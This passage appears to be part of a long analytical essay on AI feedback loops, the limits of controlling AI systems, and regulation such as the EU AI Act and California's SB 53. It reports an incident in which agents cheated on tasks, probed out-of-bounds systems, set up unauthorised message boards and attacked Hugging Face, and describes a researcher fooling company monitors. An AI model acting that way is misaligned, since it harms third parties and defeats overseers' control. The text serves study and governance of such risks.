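Tests of single agents could have revealed most of the behaviors that contributed to the incident. A developer can give an agent an impossible task and see whether it stops, cheats or explores systems it was told nothing about. The developer can also plant a note from a fictional colleague, or a "GO" from a stranger, and see whether the agent obeys. OpenAI's training records already contained warning signs. When the company searched them after the incident, it found that cheating and probing of out-of-bounds systems had increased as training went on.

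Rare behaviour is harder to catch by testing agents separately. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave a message for others, and the agents decide independently. A developer that tests 1,000 agents separately has about a 10% chance of seeing this behaviour. If 20,000 agents run together, the chance that at least one leaves a message is about 86%. One message can start an exchange, because every agent that finds it can reply.

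What happened after the first message depended on the group. The note of 12 May would have looked harmless in a test of one agent, since it was only a request for a missing file. A developer could not have predicted from such a test that a mistaken belief about the scorer would occupy hundreds of agents for days, or how much the agents could achieve by sharing discoveries. To estimate these effects, a developer would have to run many agents together in a sealed copy of the real environment, including the services they share. Even then, the result could change with the number of agents, the time they have and what the first few happen to write.

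## The argument that an AI's effects on the world cannot be controlled

A developer might build a sealed copy of one company's network to see how a group of agents would behave in it, but nobody can copy the whole world. Some people argue that a powerful enough AI system will therefore always have effects that escape control, and that these will eventually be fatal to humanity. Part of this argument rests on a real limit, that an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it, but the inference from that limit to disaster is much weaker.

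### Agents inside the world they model

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the limit with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, but every real AI system is an embedded agent, like Emmy.

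Emmy can't hold an exact model of its world, because the model would have to include Emmy's whole mind and everything else as well. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states. A world that contains this memory and just one more bit has $2^{n+1}$, so the memory can't have a different state for each state of the world. A short description may still exist if the world is regular. For example, Emmy might know the laws of physics and how the universe began, but would lack the computing power to work out most of what follows from them.

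A model can also change the thing it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road while its builders look at each map and build the road differently to prove that map wrong. No map can be right, just as no forecast was right in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a self-defeating prediction.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the unsolved problems of embedded agents into four areas:

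- Decision theory asks how to compare actions when an agent's choice is itself a fact about the world. An agent that can predict its own behaviour may know that it won't take some action, and the usual formula for that action's expected value then divides zero by zero.
- Embedded world-models are models that are small enough to fit inside the agent but still useful.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a more intelligent successor that keeps its builder's goals. People face it when they build AI systems.
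- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. A part whose only goal is to make money, for example, might ruin the project that needed the money.

An incomplete model can still predict well. Suppose an agent starts with several models, all of them wrong, and uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, to adjust its trust in each. Its loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent initially gave a model probability $\pi$, its total loss will never exceed that model's by more than $\log(1/\pi)$. For an initial probability of 1 in 1,000, this is about 6.9 in total, however long the agent runs. However, Demski and Garrabrant warn that such an agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever and that it may misjudge what causes what, which is a serious problem when it has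 to act.

Theorists have made some progress. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, considers every world that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of those worlds contains it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state the common criticisms of AIXI as an embedded agent precisely and try to prove them, mainly for one variant. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about. These agents' predictions converge on the truth if they gave the true universe some probability at the start, which is a strong assumption for an agent much smaller than its universe.

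None of this rules out control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of how air moves, because it measures the one quantity that matters and responds when it changes. Whether an AI system can be controlled in this way depends on whether its important side effects can be measured and corrected as easily.

### Systems that adapt

Complex adaptive systems, whose many parts adjust to one another, are a reason to doubt that an AI's effects on the world can be controlled. When a city builds a new motorway to relieve congestion, the extra space attracts more drivers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell, so some policies changed the spread of the disease surprisingly little. Engineers usually rely on dependable parts, separate modules and backups, but these may not help when the parts adapt. Backups can even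 make a system harder to control, as when a city closes one street and the traffic moves to the next.

Some machine learning researchers think neural networks, together with the people and software around them, should be treated as systems of this kind. They recommend overseeing a model well from the start, because a model that first learns to fool a careless overseer could gradually improve its deception as the oversight improves, much as bacteria evolve resistance when patients take too low a dose of antibiotics. They also recommend using a variety of models, avoiding self-reinforcing feedback loops, and not building some systems at all.

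Most of the examples given for this argument describe a single attempt at control. People can often see what went wrong and try again, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering chatbot. The examples are good evidence that control needs repeated measurement and correction, but they don't show that it is impossible. Repeated attempts should make control easier, provided that people can survive the first failure.

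### Substrate needs convergence

A more radical argument, called substrate needs convergence, is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gradually change in whatever ways help its hardware survive and spread, until Earth could no longer support biological life. The substrate is the physical material a system is made of, and AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have tried to explain it to AI safety researchers. *Substrate Needs Convergence* explains that the argument concerns machine ecosystems that can sustain themselves completely. Today's AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

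The argument begins with side effects. A system that runs the mines, chemical plants and factories needed to make its own parts can't foresee everything it will do to the world, because its sensors pick up limited and noisy information and every model leaves something out.

Some of these effects in turn change the system itself. It has to replace parts as they wear out, and its software continues to learn. Changes in its surroundings affect which parts it can make and what the software learns.

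The next step is natural selection. If a change to a part or a program happens to create better conditions for copying it, there will be more copies, whether or not anyone planned this. Defenders of the theory compare this to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats eat the rats, and the parasite reaches its next host, even though a rat is far more capable than the parasite. Machines can work in a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive. The defenders therefore argue that if selection favours conditions that suit machines, it will eventually make the planet uninhabitable for people, probably over decades or centuries.

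An AGI with good goals would presumably try to prevent this. The last premise is that it would fail, because the control it would need is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available to any system".

In this argument, the AI system may have no plan to seek power, and its developers may have given it exactly the goals they wanted. The argument therefore differs from the better-known worry that an AI system would deliberately seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

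Petillo distinguishes two tasks that people call control. The first is to pick a goal and keep the system close to it, as aircraft engineers do when they prevent crashes. The second is to foresee how a technology will change the world, including the people who go on to develop it, and aircraft engineers have put far less effort into this. The plough did what its inventors wanted, but the food surpluses it produced also contributed to larger populations, social classes and large-scale war. Petillo argues that success at the first task is little evidence of success at the second, and that AGI would fail at the second.

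### Do the errors build up?

The premise about side effects is true if it means only that some will be unforeseen. The premise about feedback is also plausible, because predictive policing software and chatbots already change their own later inputs. But feedback does not always make things worse. In Jabri's study, patrols deterred serious crime, which would lower the next forecast for the same streets.

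Selection needs variation, and critics point out that engineers can almost eliminate accidental variation. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, each copy of a given bit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. If the computer uses the majority value for each bit, the chance of a wrong bit is about 3 in 100 million with three copies and about 1 in 100 billion with five. An AGI could protect its goals this way for a very long time.

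Defenders reply that error correction works for bits because a correct copy is defined in advance. A system that learns is supposed to change, and nobody has a comparable standard for what it should learn next, or for how thousands of factories should affect a forest. This is a good reply, because a system could perfectly store a rule against harming people and still fail to recognise harm.

Even so, selection doesn't have to produce the outcome the defenders predict. *Toxoplasma* infects about 30% of people, and humanity has survived it. Machines could also spread to the rest of the solar system, where there is nobody to harm. The defenders would have to show that machines that disturb the biosphere always outcompete those that leave it alone.

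The argument then depends on whether control can keep up with the AI's effects, which critics and defenders agree is the main point in dispute in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. One critic accepts that small errors are nearly inevitable but denies that they must build up, because people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. They keep backups, run the systems well below their limits, and correct errors before they spread. The critic argues that a more intelligent system should be better at this.

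An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $e_t$ be the accumulated damage from side effects. In each period, corrections remove a share $c$ of the damage, feedback makes the rest 20% larger, and new side effects add one unit:

$$e_{t+1} = 1.2\,(1-c)\,e_t + 1.$$

| Share corrected each period | Damage after 10 periods | Damage after 50 periods | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
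| 0% | 26 | 45,497 | Grows without limit |
| 10% | 14.5 | 574 | Grows without limit |
| 20% | 8.4 | 21.8 | Settles at 25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | Settles at 2.5 |

The damage stays limited if $c$ is more than one sixth, so control can be very incomplete and still work. Retraining settles for much the same reason when the world reacts weakly enough to a model. Even if no system can model all of its effects, whether those effects get out of hand depends on the size of these numbers.

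Defenders could object that an average hides the errors that matter. If a system corrects most errors but can't detect one kind at all, that kind will keep growing by 20% per period. An error that starts at a millionth of a unit will reach a full unit in 76 periods, and selection favours errors that escape detection. I think this is the best version of their case, but it has a gap.

An error that makes the planet uninhabitable has to change the planet's air, temperature or land, and a system could measure those changes without understanding what caused them. Defenders of the argument would have to show that such measurements always come too late to prevent the harm.

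Their main example is a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024, even though two earlier crashes had led to closer supervision. Small events, such as a worker getting distracted, can add up to a failure that nobody planned for. Defenders add that it is hard even to know which details a model can safely leave out. But nobody died in the 2024 accident, and regulators grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them. The example shows that control sometimes fails, but also that outsiders can correct a failure before it spreads.

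Defenders also argue that larger systems are harder to control, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs, and one with 10,000 parts has about 50 million. But most pairs in a well-designed system never interact, and most interactions don't matter. The number of pairs also doesn't measure how much control is needed or how much is available, so it can't show that the available control is insufficient.

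The published summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, also leaves out the proof of the last premise, and in it Petillo does not take a position on whether the argument is true. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender of the argument replied that there was no point in presenting the formal reasoning before people understood the premises. That may be so, but the argument depends mainly on the last premise, which is still asserted without proof.

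### One early action, and the comparison with humanity

Some critics think that an aligned AI system could avoid the problem if, before it had much effect on the world, it designed a successor with such good error correction that its goals would practically never change. The successor could then gain enough power to decide what happens on Earth, instead of leaving this to selection. Defenders of the argument reply that the successor would still have to observe the world, act and correct its mistakes, so the same limits would apply to it. Both sides assume what they need to prove. The critics assume that a nearly perfect successor is possible, though how to build one is the unsolved problem of robust delegation, and the defenders assume that its remaining errors would be fatal.

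Another critic suggests that if the theory is true, an aligned AGI would work this out and shut itself down. Defenders of the theory point out that this works only if the system starts out aligned and stays aligned long enough to reach that conclusion.

The argument also seems to prove too much, since the same reasoning implies that humanity is certain to destroy itself. People can't foresee all the effects of their actions either, and competition rewards groups that grow at the expense of their surroundings. Petillo replies that people need the biosphere to survive, so damage to it eventually gives them a reason to stop, whereas self-sufficient machines would have no such reason.

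This is a real difference, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that imperfect control and selection don't guarantee disaster, since something else can counteract them. For machines, that could be continued dependence on people for power, parts or permission to operate. The theory would then be an argument against making machines self-sufficient, which is a narrower conclusion than its defenders' view that nobody should build AGI.

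### What mathematicians have proved

Computer scientists have proved some similar-sounding limits on checking whether a system is safe. These limits don't depend on evolution or on any claim about how errors build up.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A perfect harm checker, a program that always correctly determines whether another program will harm people, could be used to do this. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one could write a combined program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and harms people as soon as $T$ stops. The combined program causes harm if and only if $T$ stops, so checking it for harm would determine whether $T$ stops.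 A perfect harm checker therefore can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a perfect checker, which must judge every possible program correctly and allow every harmless one. A checker that blocks any program it can't verify as harmless could be completely safe, though it would also block some harmless programs. Developers can also build only programs that they know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help with superintelligence, because a system restricted enough to check may be too limited to cure diseases or end poverty. That worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't settle whether such a system would be useful.

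They also discuss busy beavers, very simple theoretical computers that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them all. In 2016 nobody knew the record for machines with five states, because about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever but nobody could prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. So people can solve particular cases of a problem that is unsolvable in general. But the difficulty can rise quickly. One six-state machine already known in 2016 runs for more than $10^{36534}$ steps before it stops.

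Alfonseca and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason to feel safe. They consider it unclear whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies such limits to alignment. An ideal test would never approve a misaligned system (soundness), never reject an aligned one (completeness), and finish in a reasonable time (tractability). Agarwal argues that no test can meet all three conditions for every system and every possible input, though a test can meet any two.

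One reason is computational. For ordinary neural networks, checking even simple properties is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most experts believe none exists. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method, however slow, works in every case. Agarwal notes that today's language models have finite memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result strictly applies to them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the hardness results to finite systems but acknowledges that many individual properties may be easy to check.

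The other reason is that a test can cover only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a program that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold $\theta$. The program counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who never tries an input in that range can't tell the aligned program from the misaligned one.

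But a tester who knows the rule can try 0.05, where the first program outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Agarwal's lower bound on the error comes from moving the boundary to the worst possible place after the tester has chosen the inputs. The proof also assumes that the tester sees only outputs. Anyone who could read the program's code would compare $\theta$ with 0.05. Programmers do something similar when they prove that a sorting program works on every possible list, which no number of trials could establish. The real problem is much harder than this example, because nobody knows where the boundary is for a language model with billions of weights, or how to read it from the weights. But this is a limit of current methods, and the theorem doesn't show that it must remain.

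### When the worst case matters

A worst-case theorem establishes that at least one hard case exists, but not how common such cases are or whether a real system is one of them. Safety researchers still have good reasons to care about rare cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that most AI researchers try to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to limit the worst outcomes. If a model passes 99.9% of a test, the 0.1% it fails is more informative, particularly when attackers, or the system itself, may look for such cases.

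Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate when many people use a system. If 300,000 independent tests find no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000. At 100 million uses a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use.

One way around Agarwal's limits is to guarantee good behaviour only for a restricted set of inputs that the system is likely to meet. Feedback loops threaten this approach because the system's own effects can lead to inputs outside that set, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Großmann discusses a more ambitious proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which would combine a formal safety requirement with a model of the world and a program that checks the system against both. Its guarantees would be only as good as the model of the world, and an embedded agent can't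 have a complete one.

Partial guarantees can still be valuable. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves limits on alignment but also gives methods that achieve it under certain conditions. A finite sample from a large number of possible situations will underrepresent the rare, harmful ones, so Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight where safety matters most instead of spreading it evenly.

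### What current tests leave out

Developers could do better well before they reach any mathematical limit, because current tests leave out some things that matter when people use a model. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 well-known benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Two trained coders independently checked whether each benchmark scored eight features of real interactions, such as asking for clarification, remembering what the user said, and repairing misunderstandings.

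None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a model helps its users check its answers, for example by citing evidence or saying how uncertain it is. Only one gave any weight to users' control over how the model works, and it did so indirectly. Using real conversations did not solve the problem. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores a single response at a time. Chatbot Arena covered four of the eight features at least partly, while Arena-Hard, which reuses its prompts, covered only one.

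Vishwarupe and colleagues drew on research into how people use computers to choose the features, and they accept that other researchers would have chosen differently. A missing feature also doesn't prove that models are bad at it. Clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks, which companies might cite as direct evidence of real use, measure whether the product meets the company's goals. In April 2025, these figures looked good for a chatbot that flattered its users.

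Helping users check answers matters for control in particular because it raises the share of errors that someone corrects. A user who notices a mistake can stop it before it reaches a report, a web page or another model's training data. Developers could measure this now by giving people answers with known mistakes and counting how many they catch with each version of a system.

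## Dividing the work between engineering and rules for developers

A company that could find and break a feedback loop may have no incentive to do so, and laws can create one. Some existing rules cover the data a system learns from, others the decision to use the system, and others the harm it causes. No single rule covers a whole loop, and some of the most relevant duties do not apply yet.

### Europe's AI Act

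The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. The Act's rules on accuracy and robustness, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 15*, require these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must also minimise the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against any that remain.

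This duty covers how a system's actions affect what it learns next. A provider could meet it with a method like Ensign and colleagues' correction, which gives less weight to crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled districts. But the wording leaves out many cases. A chatbot that flatters everyone equally is not obviously biased. An agent whose tweets become more toxic as it rereads its own drafts has fixed weights, so it may not count as a system that keeps learning. Most chatbots and navigation apps are also not high-risk systems.

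The Act may not cover the police software that Ensign and colleagues studied. The only police tools it lists as high-risk are those used to assess individual people, evaluate the reliability of evidence or detect lies. A map of streets where burglaries are likely does not clearly fit any of these categories.

Article 5 bans some crime prediction, but again only for individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or a personality assessment. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a police force that predicts criminal behaviour from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban removes the forecast from the loop, and it applies to both the companies that sell such systems and the police forces that use them.

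The ban does not apply when the system supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. It also does not cover forecasts about places, though Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* notes that it applies if the police use the location data to profile a person. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that systems outside the ban will count as high-risk, but that claim seems too broad, since it would include a map of burglaries. About a year after the ban took effect, the Forum knew of no announced enforcement.

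Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, the aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring could reveal a feedback loop that starts only after release. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, it should include interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but not sensitive operational data from the police. If patrol records fall under that exception, a provider would lack the data it needs to correct a crime forecast, and the police force would have to correct it instead.

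In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed many of these duties.

| Rule | New systems | Systems released before that date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on some individual crime prediction (Article 5) | Since 2 February 2025 | Also covered |
| Feedback loops in listed uses, such as hiring and credit (Article 15) | From 2 December 2027 | Covered only after a significant change of design |
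| Feedback loops in regulated products, such as medical devices (Article 15) | From 2 August 2028 | Covered only after a significant change of design |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready in time.

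It is less clear whether Article 72 already applies. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats it as binding since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. It probably has little practical effect yet, because every system on sale today was released before the new dates. Apart from the bans, the Act applies to such high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after those dates. The Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan the monitoring.

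One provision about feedback loops seems to apply already. It permits companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The European Union states that this provision does not require companies to look for bias.

Developers of large general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Omnibus also put the Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office can demand access to such a system, inspect the company's premises and order the company to keep data. These powers could help outsiders find the cause of a loop, but the Office can use them only to enforce duties in the Act, none of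 which mentions sycophancy.

### Incident reports and a lawsuit in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

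The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

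The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet this definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Whitford (2026) points out in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that American lawmakers more generally have no settled way to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that fall short of an imminent catastrophe.

Feedback loops also tend to cause harm in small amounts. Suppose an update that makes a chatbot more flattering seriously harms one in a million of its 500 million weekly users. That is 500 people a week, but each is a separate case, and the developer may not know about most of them. SB 53 makes the developer report the harm at the end of a loop, so it works best when that harm is sudden and easy to recognise.

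California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit of this kind makes harm to others more expensive for the developer without requiring any particular change to a model, so the developer has to decide what to change.

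Much will depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. As Großmann points out, negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time, not by how it turned out. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June help the state's case. OpenAI could answer that nobody could have predicted from those signs that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

Much of the public evidence about the attack comes from OpenAI's account and from investigators it invited in. A company that expects its disclosures to be cited in lawsuits against it has a reason to disclose less next time, unless the law requires disclosure.

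### Outside investigators

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their users or developers, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the major companies. Investigators would establish what the agents did, whether they deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

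This requires a lot of access. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could test OpenAI's theory that training for authorised teamwork taught its agents to set up unauthorised message boards.

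The right remedy for a harmful action depends on its cause. An agent that attacks a website because it misread its instructions needs clearer instructions, while one that understood them and attacked anyway needs different training. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action does not by itself prove that a model is misaligned. It adds that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations.

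The investigation that OpenAI allowed in August fell well short of METR's list. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigation shouldn't be called "independent" because OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish. More fundamentally, OpenAI could have refused the investigation altogether. A legal duty to preserve the model and admit investigators would remove that choice.

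Voluntary access has still produced useful results. In METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), a researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR's *Updates* describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October that found new weaknesses. METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a verdict on each model at release. These assessments suit feedback loops better because they can cover unreleased models, the monitoring around them and what happened since the last visit.

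### Amodei's plan for frontier companies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to turn some of this into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

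The waiting period targets a loop in which a model's work shapes its successor. Suppose a company builds a new generation every six months, and each generation makes an inherited flaw 20% worse. After six generations, or three years, the flaw is about three times its original size. If a 90-day wait stretches each cycle to nine months, the company builds only four generations in three years, and the flaw roughly doubles. The wait slows the growth but doesn't stop it. It helps most if someone uses the extra months to find the flaw, so the plan's evaluators matter more than the length of the wait.

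David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, and lawmakers would be tempted to rely on its experience when they write the details. That is a good reason to keep the companies from designing their own tests and to exempt small developers whose models pose little risk, but the tests could still be necessary, since a rule can benefit both its proposer and the public.

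Even a well-designed version would not cover many loops. It would apply to a few companies' most capable models, but the evidence from police software, recommenders and small chatbots shows that loops can form without a capable model. A 90-day wait is also short compared with the time generated text takes to reach another model's training data.

### Agents with different owners

All of these measures assume that someone can identify the responsible developer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what happens when that gets harder. The report classifies groups of agents by how much common authority exists over them.

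Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent, as in Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancies. It can change the agents' instructions, limit their access or shut the whole group down. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. Each controls its own agents but has to persuade the others to change theirs, and their interests may conflict. In "open environments", agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. The agent that left offers to collaborate on GitHub during the UK government's tests was in an open environment.

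A company loses access to the controls as its agents move from its own network to the internet. Reid and colleagues therefore ask who can act on each risk, and find that for some risks no existing body can. They make no policy recommendations, but they point to missing foundations, such as a standard way to establish an agent's identity and better methods for testing agents together. Without identification, the operators of a website under attack can't tell whose agents are responsible, and the agents' owners may not know either.

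Identifying the agents would not by itself settle who is to blame. Suppose 30 companies each run an agent that sends one request per second to a public service, and the service fails when it gets more than 20 per second. If any one company had stayed away, the service would still have received 29 requests per second and failed. Under the usual legal test, a company caused the failure only if it would not have happened without that company's actions, so no company meets the test. Each can also show that its agent behaved reasonably when tested alone.

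Courts have dealt with similar problems, such as several factories polluting the same river, and can hold the contributors jointly responsible. But it may be simpler to give the duty to whoever runs the shared service. If the operator limits each agent to one request every two seconds, the service receives 15 requests per second and keeps working, and nobody has to prove fault. The limit has to apply to each owner as well as each agent, or a company could get around it by running more agents.

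Matching prices are harder to deal with, because the agents might not be breaking any marketplace rules and the operator may earn a commission on every sale. A competition authority can investigate and doesn't profit from high prices, but it would need records from all the sellers. Großmann proposes that everyone who deploys an agent, enables its actions or supplies its resources be identifiable and accountable. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among them.

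### How far engineering can go

Better engineering can make rules more necessary. It can make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but still too risky for society, because the developer bears only part of the harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this a "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*.

Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit of 10, all of which goes to the developer, and that a failure would do harm of 100. The developer pays for a share $s$ of the harm, and the probability of failure is $p$. The developer gains from a release if

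$$10 > 100\,s\,p,$$

while society gains only if $10 > 100\,p$, which means that $p$ must be below 0.1. With $s = 0.2$, the developer releases the system whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

| Probability of failure | Does the developer release it? | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No | 0 |
| 0.30 | Yes | −20 |
| 0.05 | Yes | +5 |

In this example, alignment work that halves the risk from 0.60 to 0.30 leaves society worse off because the developer's interests differ from everyone else's. Full liability would align them by raising $s$ to 1, which would make the developer wait until $p$ fell below 0.1. Licensing, which Guest and colleagues suggest, would instead let a regulator block the release directly. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable, provided that its supporters watch for such effects.

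Großmann is more sceptical of alignment itself, claiming that it is not well defined, cannot be solved, and would not be enough for safety.

The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what they want, often can't express it, and change their minds, sometimes because of AI. Großmann calls this last effect "performative target shift", by analogy with performative prediction. Even a narrow goal such as removing gender stereotypes requires a choice. Researchers have removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a model while keeping the one between "queen" and "female", but they had to decide for themselves which associations were stereotypes.

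Großmann argues that alignment is unsolvable because nobody can guarantee good behaviour in an open-ended world, even with an agreed goal. Some of the obstacles are the limits on checking and testing that Alfonseca and Agarwal proved, and others are more practical. For example, a model that is forbidden to attack software might recognise a previously unknown flaw in a popular security library. If it avoids the flawed function when it writes a chat program, an attacker can tell from the odd workaround where to look.

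Großmann's claim that alignment isn't sufficient concerns what happens after a model is released. An aligned model might explain unfamiliar software to a small group of hackers, interpret its logs and adapt a piece of code. Each of these actions is permissible by itself, but together they could make possible an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned. Großmann also argues that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned, so developers have to establish alignment again for each group, and again when that group interacts with people and institutions.

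The claim about solvability is the easiest to dispute, because it holds alignment to a standard that no branch of engineering meets. Nobody has solved aircraft safety once and for all, but flying has become very safe. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions, and many of the most important failures involve no deep disagreement about values. For example, OpenAI, its users and Hugging Face all agreed that the agents should not break into Hugging Face. The claim about sufficiency is much stronger, because it holds even if developers get everything right. A perfectly obedient navigation app can still help cause a traffic jam.

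One response is to extend the engineering to groups of agents. Großmann cites proposals to simulate agents cooperating and competing, and to test whether monitoring, sanctions and repair keep them from exhausting a shared resource. Großmann objects that this only moves the problem up a level, since an aligned group still has to deal with the world outside it. But engineers routinely move problems up a level. They test an engine, then the whole aircraft, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. The approach fails only when nobody is responsible for the next level, and assigning that responsibility is a matter of governance.

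Another approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, aims to prove that a system is safe relative to a model of the world. To cover feedback loops, that model would have to include how users, competitors and other agents react, which is the part people understand least. The approach is more promising where engineers can keep the system's environment simple. For instance, they could prove that an agent never sends more than one request per minute or never writes outside one folder, without predicting anyone's reaction. Such guarantees prevent some loops, but they can't show that the permitted requests are harmless.

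Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers have concentrated too much on the model. A model that writes a polite email has no information about whether the sender will attach a virus. An email filter can check the attachment, so the defence belongs in the filter. Their later work treats AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it.

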